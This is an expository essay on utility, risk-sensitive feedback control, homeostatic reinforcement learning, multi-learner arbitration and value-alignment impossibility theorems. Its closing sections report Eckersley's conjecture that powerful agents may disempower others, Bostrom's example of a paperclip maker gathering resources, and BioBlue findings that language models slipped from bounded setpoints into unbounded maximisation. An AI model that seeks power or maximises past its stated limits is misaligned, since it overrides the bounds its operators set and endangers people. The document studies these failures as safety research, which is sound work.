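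Suppose a controller must choose between a sure cost of 6 and an even chance of a cost of 0 or 10. The formula treats the gamble as equivalent to a sure cost of 6.2 when θ is 0.1, 5 in the risk-neutral case and 3.8 when θ is −0.1, so only the risk-averse controller chooses the sure cost of 6. Unlike the average-forecast loop, all three controllers obey the independence axiom, because each scores every possible total cost before averaging.

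In the room with additive noise, the formula gives a gain of 1 / (2 − 2θW).

| Variance of the noise, W | Gain with θ = −0.1 | Gain with θ = 0 | Gain with θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A risk-averse controller corrects more strongly in noisy conditions because the error is squared, so a disturbance increases the penalty more when it adds to a large remaining error. Correcting now reduces that risk, and the effort required is known in advance. In simulations, *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) also found that a larger risk parameter held the state more tightly but took more effort. However, with θ at 0.1, the average of the exponential becomes infinite once W reaches 5, so the problem has no solution.

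A single gain still doesn't show whether a controller is risk-averse. The gain of 0.83 in the table would also be best for a risk-neutral controller that put a weight of 0.2 on squared effort instead of 1. An observer has to change the noise to tell the two apart. If W falls from 4 to 1, the risk-averse controller's gain falls to 0.56, while the risk-neutral controller's gain stays at 0.83.

Where the observer adds the noise also matters. Jang proves that random noise added to the controller's output leaves the risk-sensitive gain unchanged if the cost function counts the actual effort, including the noise. If the cost function counts only the intended effort, the gain changes. An experimenter who added noise to the actuator and saw no change in gain could therefore mistake a risk-averse controller for a risk-neutral one.

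### Steering a noisy ball

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, had six people steer a virtual ball that took one second to reach a line while random forces pushed it sideways. Participants moved a hand left or right to push the ball back towards the centre of the line. They tried to minimise a score that added the squared final error to the squared effort made along the way. The researchers used two levels of this noise and two penalties for effort, and estimated each person's gains from how their pushes depended on the ball's position and velocity 150 milliseconds earlier.

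Five of the six participants had significantly higher position gains in the noisier condition when effort was lightly penalized, and four did when it was heavily penalized. The researchers also estimated each person's risk parameter separately at each penalty level, and the two estimates were consistent for five of the six. A risk-neutral controller did not behave this way in simulations with realistic sensory noise and delays.

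These results are good evidence against a risk-neutral controller that minimises the displayed score, but weaker evidence of risk aversion. As Nagengast and colleagues point out, someone may be risk-averse about money but not about its logarithm. The same problem arises for errors. Suppose a participant privately cared about the fourth power of the error. With a remaining error of m and noise of variance W, the average penalty is m⁴ + 6m²W + 3W². The middle term penalises the remaining error more heavily as the noise increases, so this participant would also correct more strongly, while minimising only an average. Large errors could help distinguish the two explanations, because exponential risk aversion keeps the correction proportional to the error, whereas a fourth-power penalty makes it grow faster.

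### Observations that would fix a scale

To find a utility scale for a system of loops, an observer needs to see it choose between options with different spreads, such as a precise heater that always gives 19 degrees and an erratic one that gives 10 or 30. The observer can then adjust the sure temperature until the system chooses each option equally often. For two coin tosses, the table gives the sure temperatures, at or below the setpoint of 20, that would produce this even split.

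| What the system minimises | Toss between 10 and 20 | Toss between 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the average forecast | 15 | 20 |
| Expected size of the error | 15 | 10 |
| Expected squared error | 12.9 | 10 |
| Exponential of the squared error, with θ = 0.01 | 12.1 | 10 |

The first toss separates the three systems that average last, but it can't distinguish the average-forecast loop from one that minimises the expected size of the error. For that, the observer needs the second toss, which has outcomes on both sides of the setpoint.

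In *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021) used this balancing method with two monkeys. They found the guaranteed amount of juice that each monkey treated as equal to a gamble with equal chances of nothing and 0.5 millilitres, and put it halfway up the utility scale. They then split each half in the same way. The monkeys' utility curves were S-shaped, meaning that they sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when the amounts were large.

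The researchers also estimated a scale from choices between two safe amounts, assuming that a monkey would choose the larger amount more reliably when the difference in utility was greater. This scale was nearly straight and predicted choices between safe amounts, which the scale from the gambles did not. The mismatch could partly reflect the assumption that choices are equally noisy at all amounts. Still, it supports the statistician Leonard Savage's warning, quoted in *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002), against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with utility in riskless situations.

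A scale measured with even odds also needs testing at other odds. If the independence axiom holds, the same scale should predict choices when the chance of 10 degrees is one in ten. The observer should keep the system's other needs constant during these tests, since *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys* found that monkeys became more willing to gamble as they accumulated rewards within a session.

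With several loops, the observer also has to find out whether the attitude to risk belongs to each loop or to the whole system. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance that hunger and thirst are both 2 units from their setpoints or both exactly at them. In a second gamble, exactly one of them is 2 units away, with an even chance of either. A system that adds up separate expected penalties is indifferent between the gambles, whatever the loops' gains, because each need has the same even chance of being unmet in both. If the system instead applies the exponential cost to the sum of the squared errors, with θ at 0.1, the first gamble has a value of 4.8 and the second a value of 4, so the system prefers the second, in which exactly one need is unmet.

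## Learning agents with several setpoints

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An engineer who wants such an agent to hold several variables near their setpoints can reward a single learner for reducing one overall distance from all of them. The utility function is then explicit, because the agent computes it. Alternatively, the engineer can give each setpoint its own learner and have the agent add up the learners' estimates whenever it acts, but the total may lead to actions that are good for none of the setpoints.

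### One distance from every setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as

D = (|e₁|ⁿ + |e₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors in variables such as blood glucose and body temperature. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers D, so a meal that takes an animal well past its setpoint earns a negative reward. If both exponents are 1, D is the sum of the errors. Keramati and Gutkin assume that n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. The table shows the reward for a mouthful of food when n is 4 and m is 2.

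| Effect of the mouthful | Thirst | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger falls from 8 to 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Hunger falls from 4 to 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Hunger falls from 4 to 3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Hunger falls from 4 to 3 | 8 | 1.3 |

Food is worth more to an animal when it is hungrier, because n exceeds m, and less when it is thirstier, because m exceeds 1. Both effects have some experimental support. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

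Only n affects how the agent ranks states, since taking a root never changes which of two sums is larger. When n is 2, a hunger of 4 with no thirst is better than a hunger and thirst of 3 each (a sum of 16 against 18). When n is 4, the balanced state is better (162 against 256). As n grows, the ranking depends more on the largest error and approaches that of an organism that considers only that error.

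The other exponent, m, changes the size of the differences in drive, which matters for gambles and delays. In the earlier example, one gamble leaves hunger and thirst both at 2 or both at 0, and the other leaves exactly one of them at 2. With the exponents in the table, the average drive is 2.8 in the first gamble and 4 in the second, so the agent prefers its needs to be met or unmet together. If m were 1, it would be indifferent. But m can't affect a simple choice between eating and drinking, because thirst reduces the reward for food without changing which choice leaves the lower drive. It could affect a choice between eating and saving effort, if effort is itself penalized. Keramati and Gutkin remark that one does not play chess on an empty stomach, but chess has no setpoint, and they leave such rewards for future work.

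They also prove that collecting reward and staying near the setpoints are the same objective, provided that the agent discounts the future. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, less than 1, for each step of delay. For any path that ends at the setpoints,

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive.

With γ at 0.9, a path that takes the drive from 10 to 4 and then to 0 gives a total reward of 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. A path from 10 to 9 to 0 gives 9.1. Maximising reward therefore minimises the discounted sum of the drive over time. Without discounting, both paths give 10, and so does a path that raises the drive to 50 before reducing it to 0. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount in order to stay healthy, but this depends on rewarding changes in the drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would return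 quickly to its setpoints even without discounting.

Unlike a plain feedback loop, the learner can act before there is an error. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In one experiment, rats received a cue before each daily alcohol injection, and after eight days the injection hardly lowered their temperature. When the cue came without the injection, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up at the cue reduces the error that the alcohol will cause.

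An agent with an explicit utility can behave as if it had a different one. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for each mouthful of very tasty food. If the drive is the squared error and a mouthful has size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T / (2K), although no part of the agent stores this higher setpoint. A bonus of 8 on mouthfuls of size 2 is equivalent to raising it by 2 units, and halving the mouthful size without changing the bonus increases this to 4.

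A system with one variable, such as body weight, that settles through a balance of opposing influences can be rewritten as one with a setpoint and an energy function. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this is true of any system that settles this way, but it isn't always true with two variables. The puck with unequal cross-gains settles reliably but has no potential function.

### Separate learners that never move

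Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents made of several learners. Each learner estimates the total discounted reward it will receive if the agent takes a given action. An arbiter adds the learners' estimates for each available action and takes the action with the highest sum.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how such an agent can get stuck. Suppose the agent stands at a junction with goals one step to the north, east and west. Each goal gives a reward of 1 on arrival and has its own learner, and γ is 0.9. If the agent goes north, the northern learner gets 1 at once. The other two goals are then two steps away, so their learners each estimate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the sum is 2.62. If the agent stays where it is, each learner estimates that its goal will be reached just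 one step later, and the sum is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The agent therefore stays, and since it faces the same choice at every step, it never moves.

| Action | Sum of the learners' estimates | Most the agent could really collect |
|---|---|---|
| Move to one of the goals | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| Stay for one step, then move | 2.7 | 2.22 |

Each estimate would be correct if that learner chose every later action. But the agent can't go north, east and west on the same step, and the total value of staying counts all three moves. The arbiter adds up three separate maximums when it should find the maximum of the sum. Researchers call this mistake the illusion of control, and Laroche and colleagues call a state where it traps the agent an attractor. In this example, the agent is trapped whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because staying has a strictly higher total value than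 any move.

The two thermostats rest at 20 degrees because their total penalty is lowest there. The stuck agent also rests at a stable point, and its choice fits a consistent ranking that puts the junction first. It would pass a test for cyclic preferences even though it earns no reward for any of its learners, so a coherent compromise is not necessarily a good one.

Laroche and colleagues found the same fault in a simple video game. The player collects fruit in a maze and avoids two ghosts that move at random. Each of the 75 possible fruit positions has its own learner. With γ at 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but five extra steps reduced a fruit's value by about 99%, compared with 41% when γ was 0.9. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, the learners with the low γ could no longer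 detect distant fruit.

A better remedy is to estimate values under the joint policy, which is the actions the arbiter will actually take. If the agent's policy is to stay at the junction for ever, each learner's estimate for staying falls to zero, and the arbiter chooses to move. Russell and Zimdars showed that summing the learners' estimates leads to the best overall policy if each learner uses Sarsa, an algorithm that updates its estimates from the action the agent takes next. The overall policy is worse with Q-learning, which assumes the learner's own best action comes next. In the maze, learners that predicted the arbiter's choices did almost as well as the low-γ learners, and they did better under noise even when its variance was 100 times larger.

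Laroche and colleagues prove that this remedy gives the best policy if every learner observes the full state. The learners then act together like one agent that maximises the sum of their rewards, although none of them has that goal. If each learner observes only its own part of the world, it has to guess what the arbiter will do, and the guarantee no longer holds. The estimates still converged in all the experiments. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts the method to ranked goals by transforming the learners' rewards so that their sum respects the ranking.

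### Arrow's theorem and the missing scale

Adding the learners' estimates makes sense only if their rewards are on the same scale. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a simulated rabbit with one learner for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Suppose the food learner estimates the value of moving towards food at 5 and of running away at 3, while the wolf learner's estimates are 1 and 2. The sums are 6 and 5, so the rabbit goes for the food. If a different programmer had written the wolf learner with rewards ten times as large, it would still make the same choices when in sole control, but the sums would be 15 and 23, so the rabbit would run.

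One might therefore want an arbitration rule that ignores the scale of each learner's estimates. Isbell and earlier colleagues argued in 2006 that no satisfactory rule of this kind exists. They treated the learners as voters and applied a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the last century. An ideal rule would meet five conditions:

- It works for any set of learners.
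- If every learner prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- The choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one learner's estimates by a constant changes nothing.
- No learner always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for example, can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, as happened with the three loops with capped advantages.

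The result depends on discarding information about strength. Multiplying the estimates together would satisfy all the conditions if every estimate were positive, but the first condition also allows negative ones. A product would be useless for feedback loops anyway, because the product of the errors is zero as soon as one loop reaches its setpoint. It is simpler to give up the fourth condition. The thermostats' gains determine how much a degree of error in one loop counts relative to a degree in the other, and a weighted sum then meets the remaining conditions.

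This reply removes the impossibility but doesn't settle what justifies the gains. One answer is to tune them until the agent behaves well, although the results can be erratic. Humphrys tested a simulated robot whose learners compete for control. In each situation, a learner bids the loss it has suffered there when other learners were in control. The robot had to carry food to a nest while avoiding predators, and Humphrys varied the rewards. The table shows the results with a reward of 0.1 for reaching the nest and 0.7 for escaping a predator.

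| Reward for picking up food | Food collected per 100 steps | Predators met per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0 |

Raising the reward for food from 0.5 to 0.7 nearly stopped the robot from collecting any. Some of this may be luck, because a learner that loses heavily early in training can take control in a situation and keep it. But a reward of 0.5 would be hard to defend as the true value of food when the only argument for it is that it worked in one robot.

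For animals, evolution might supply the scale. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it shaped the exponents and setpoints in their formula, and they equate the drive with the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the animal in a given state. Each additional unit of drive would then mean a state about 2.7 times rarer, whether the cause was hunger or cold. This provides a common unit, but it doesn't measure harm, because a state may be rare either because it is deadly or because food is plentiful where the species lives.

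Simpkins and Isbell have the engineer specify the trade-off in a separate reward function. This function trains an arbitrator, which learns which of the other learners to put in charge in each situation. The arbitrator receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when it meets the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Making the wolf learner's rewards ten times larger lowered the score of an agent that added the learners' estimates, but not the score of the agent with the arbitrator. This is to be expected, since the change of scale doesn't affect which action the wolf learner recommends. The test also favoured the arbitrator, because the researchers scored both agents with its reward function. The design doesn't remove the scale problem, since someone still has to decide that a meal is worth twice as much as a step survived without one, but that decision is now explicit and made in one place.

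### Eckersley's case against a single function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley notes that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, since it assumes that preferences cannot be compared and that voters may misreport them. He is more worried about trade-offs that have no satisfactory answer even when preferences can be compared on a common scale. His examples come from population ethics, which asks how to weigh the number of people who exist against their welfare.

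One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows. Suppose there are 1,000 people at a very high welfare of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a million people whose lives are barely good, at 1, seems no worse, since everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are worth living. Giving all 1,001,000 people a welfare of 2 instead seems at least as good, because it removes a large inequality and raises the average. Raising everyone to 3 is then clearly better. But many people think the original 1,000 excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives at 3. These four judgements form a cycle, so any utility function has to contradict at least one of them.

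Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have an objective function in the strict sense. They should be able to treat two outcomes as incomparable, or assign a probability to each being better. He proves that a system that escapes such a cycle by treating outcomes as incomparable must leave at least two of the comparisons open. If it uses probabilities instead, every definite ranking still violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a quarter or more.

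The strongest reply is that the cycle shows a conflict among our intuitions, which uncertainty does not resolve. A system that allocates hospital beds has to do something, and whatever it does will favour some outcomes. Eckersley lists several policies, including doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. If a function openly violates one of the judgements, people can at least see which one and object. A system that is unsure which ranking is right can also maximise a single function by averaging over the possibilities.

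Eckersley anticipates part of this. Averaging over ethical theories needs an exchange rate between them, so the problem of the missing scale returns, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to reject one of the judgements while people disagree so deeply about which to reject. His argument supports making a system refer contested decisions to people, and incomplete preferences need not expose the system to a money pump. But it doesn't show that competing objectives in general rule out a utility function. The thermostats compete, and a fixed exchange rate between their errors is enough to give them a utility function. The judgements about populations produce a cycle because each is supposed to hold without exception.

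### Bounded goals and language models

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents will try to disempower others if they are certain of an objective that always rewards having more. With a setpoint, by contrast, too much is as bad as too little. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has proposed that AI systems should have several bounded goals, each with a setpoint, as living things do. Pihlakas considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient.

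Setpoints are attractive because they can lead an agent to balance its needs and stop once it has met them. Suppose an agent starts with empty stores of food and water and has ten units of effort, each of which adds one unit to either store. If it earns a reward of 1 for each unit of food and 0.9 for each unit of water, it spends all ten on food. If it is instead penalised for the squared distance of each store from a setpoint of 5, it spends five units on each and then has no reason to continue.

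Bounded goals can still have extreme effects. Eckersley cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. Eckersley thinks this would be easy to prevent by rounding off the probability of success or penalizing further action slightly. In a feedback loop, the rounding would be a dead zone. Neither measure would help much against a large, distant threat to the setpoint, which could give even a bounded agent, like the father in Byrnes's example, a reason to gather resources.

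An agent may also fail to treat a bounded goal as bounded. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, introduced tests for agents with several objectives, some of which involve holding a variable at a setpoint and others sharing resources. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models tasks of this type in a simplified format, to see whether the runaway maximisation that people fear from reinforcement learners also occurs in language models. The models slipped from balancing several bounded goals into maximising a single quantity without limit. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta call this behaviour strange in *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that stating a setpoint in the instructions does not ensure that a system will keep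 to it.

### What training can remove

Training should remove an incoherent trade-off if it lowers the agent's reward in situations that arise during training and the learning rule can detect the loss. A single learner rewarded for reducing its drive meets both conditions. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents began 30 units from the setpoint without knowing which actions were harmful, and on average they moved towards it. None of the 100,000 agents went more than 61 units from the setpoint during its 1,500 trials.

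With separate learners, more training may only make the fault permanent. Laroche and colleagues give a theorem that, under certain conditions, the learners' estimates converge under any fixed rule for combining them. But the resulting policy need not be the best one, and it depends on what the learners assume about later actions, not on which algorithm trains them. At the junction, the sums of 2.62 and 2.7 come from perfectly trained learners, so further practice does not free the agent, though changing the assumption does. The rabbit with mismatched rewards likewise settled at a lower score, because nothing in its training corrected the scale.

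Learners that discount at different rates can produce a reversal that training also does not remove. Suppose the food learner has a γ of 0.5 and the water learner a γ of 0.9, and the agent must choose between food worth 10 and water worth 6, both available at the same time.

| Steps until the reward | Value of food | Value of water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.86 | Water |
| 1 | 5 | 5.4 | Water |
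| 0 | 10 | 6 | Food |

An agent promised the food would pay a penny two steps ahead to exchange it for water, then another penny on arrival to change back. If the learners estimated values under the joint policy, they would predict the second exchange, and the agent would not pay for the first. It would still end up with the food, which it had ranked lower two steps earlier. Every estimate is accurate, so training has no error to correct. An engineer could prevent the reversal by giving the learners the same γ, or by having the agent remember when it made its plan and adjust the weights accordingly.

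The form of a system's output can matter more than the amount of training. Engineers often train a network on people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. If those judgements contain a cycle, a network that gives each outcome a single score will contradict some of them, because single scores cannot express a cycle. Eckersley points out that this remains true at every stage of training. A network that compares outcomes two at a time can reproduce the cycle, and training it to match the judgements more closely would make it do so more reliably.

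The language models are weaker evidence about training. They had learned from enormous amounts of text and still failed to hold several variables at their setpoints, so general training had not removed the fault. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not train the models on these tasks before testing them. A more direct experiment would penalise a model for overshooting or undershooting its setpoints over long runs, then test it with new setpoints and new combinations of needs.
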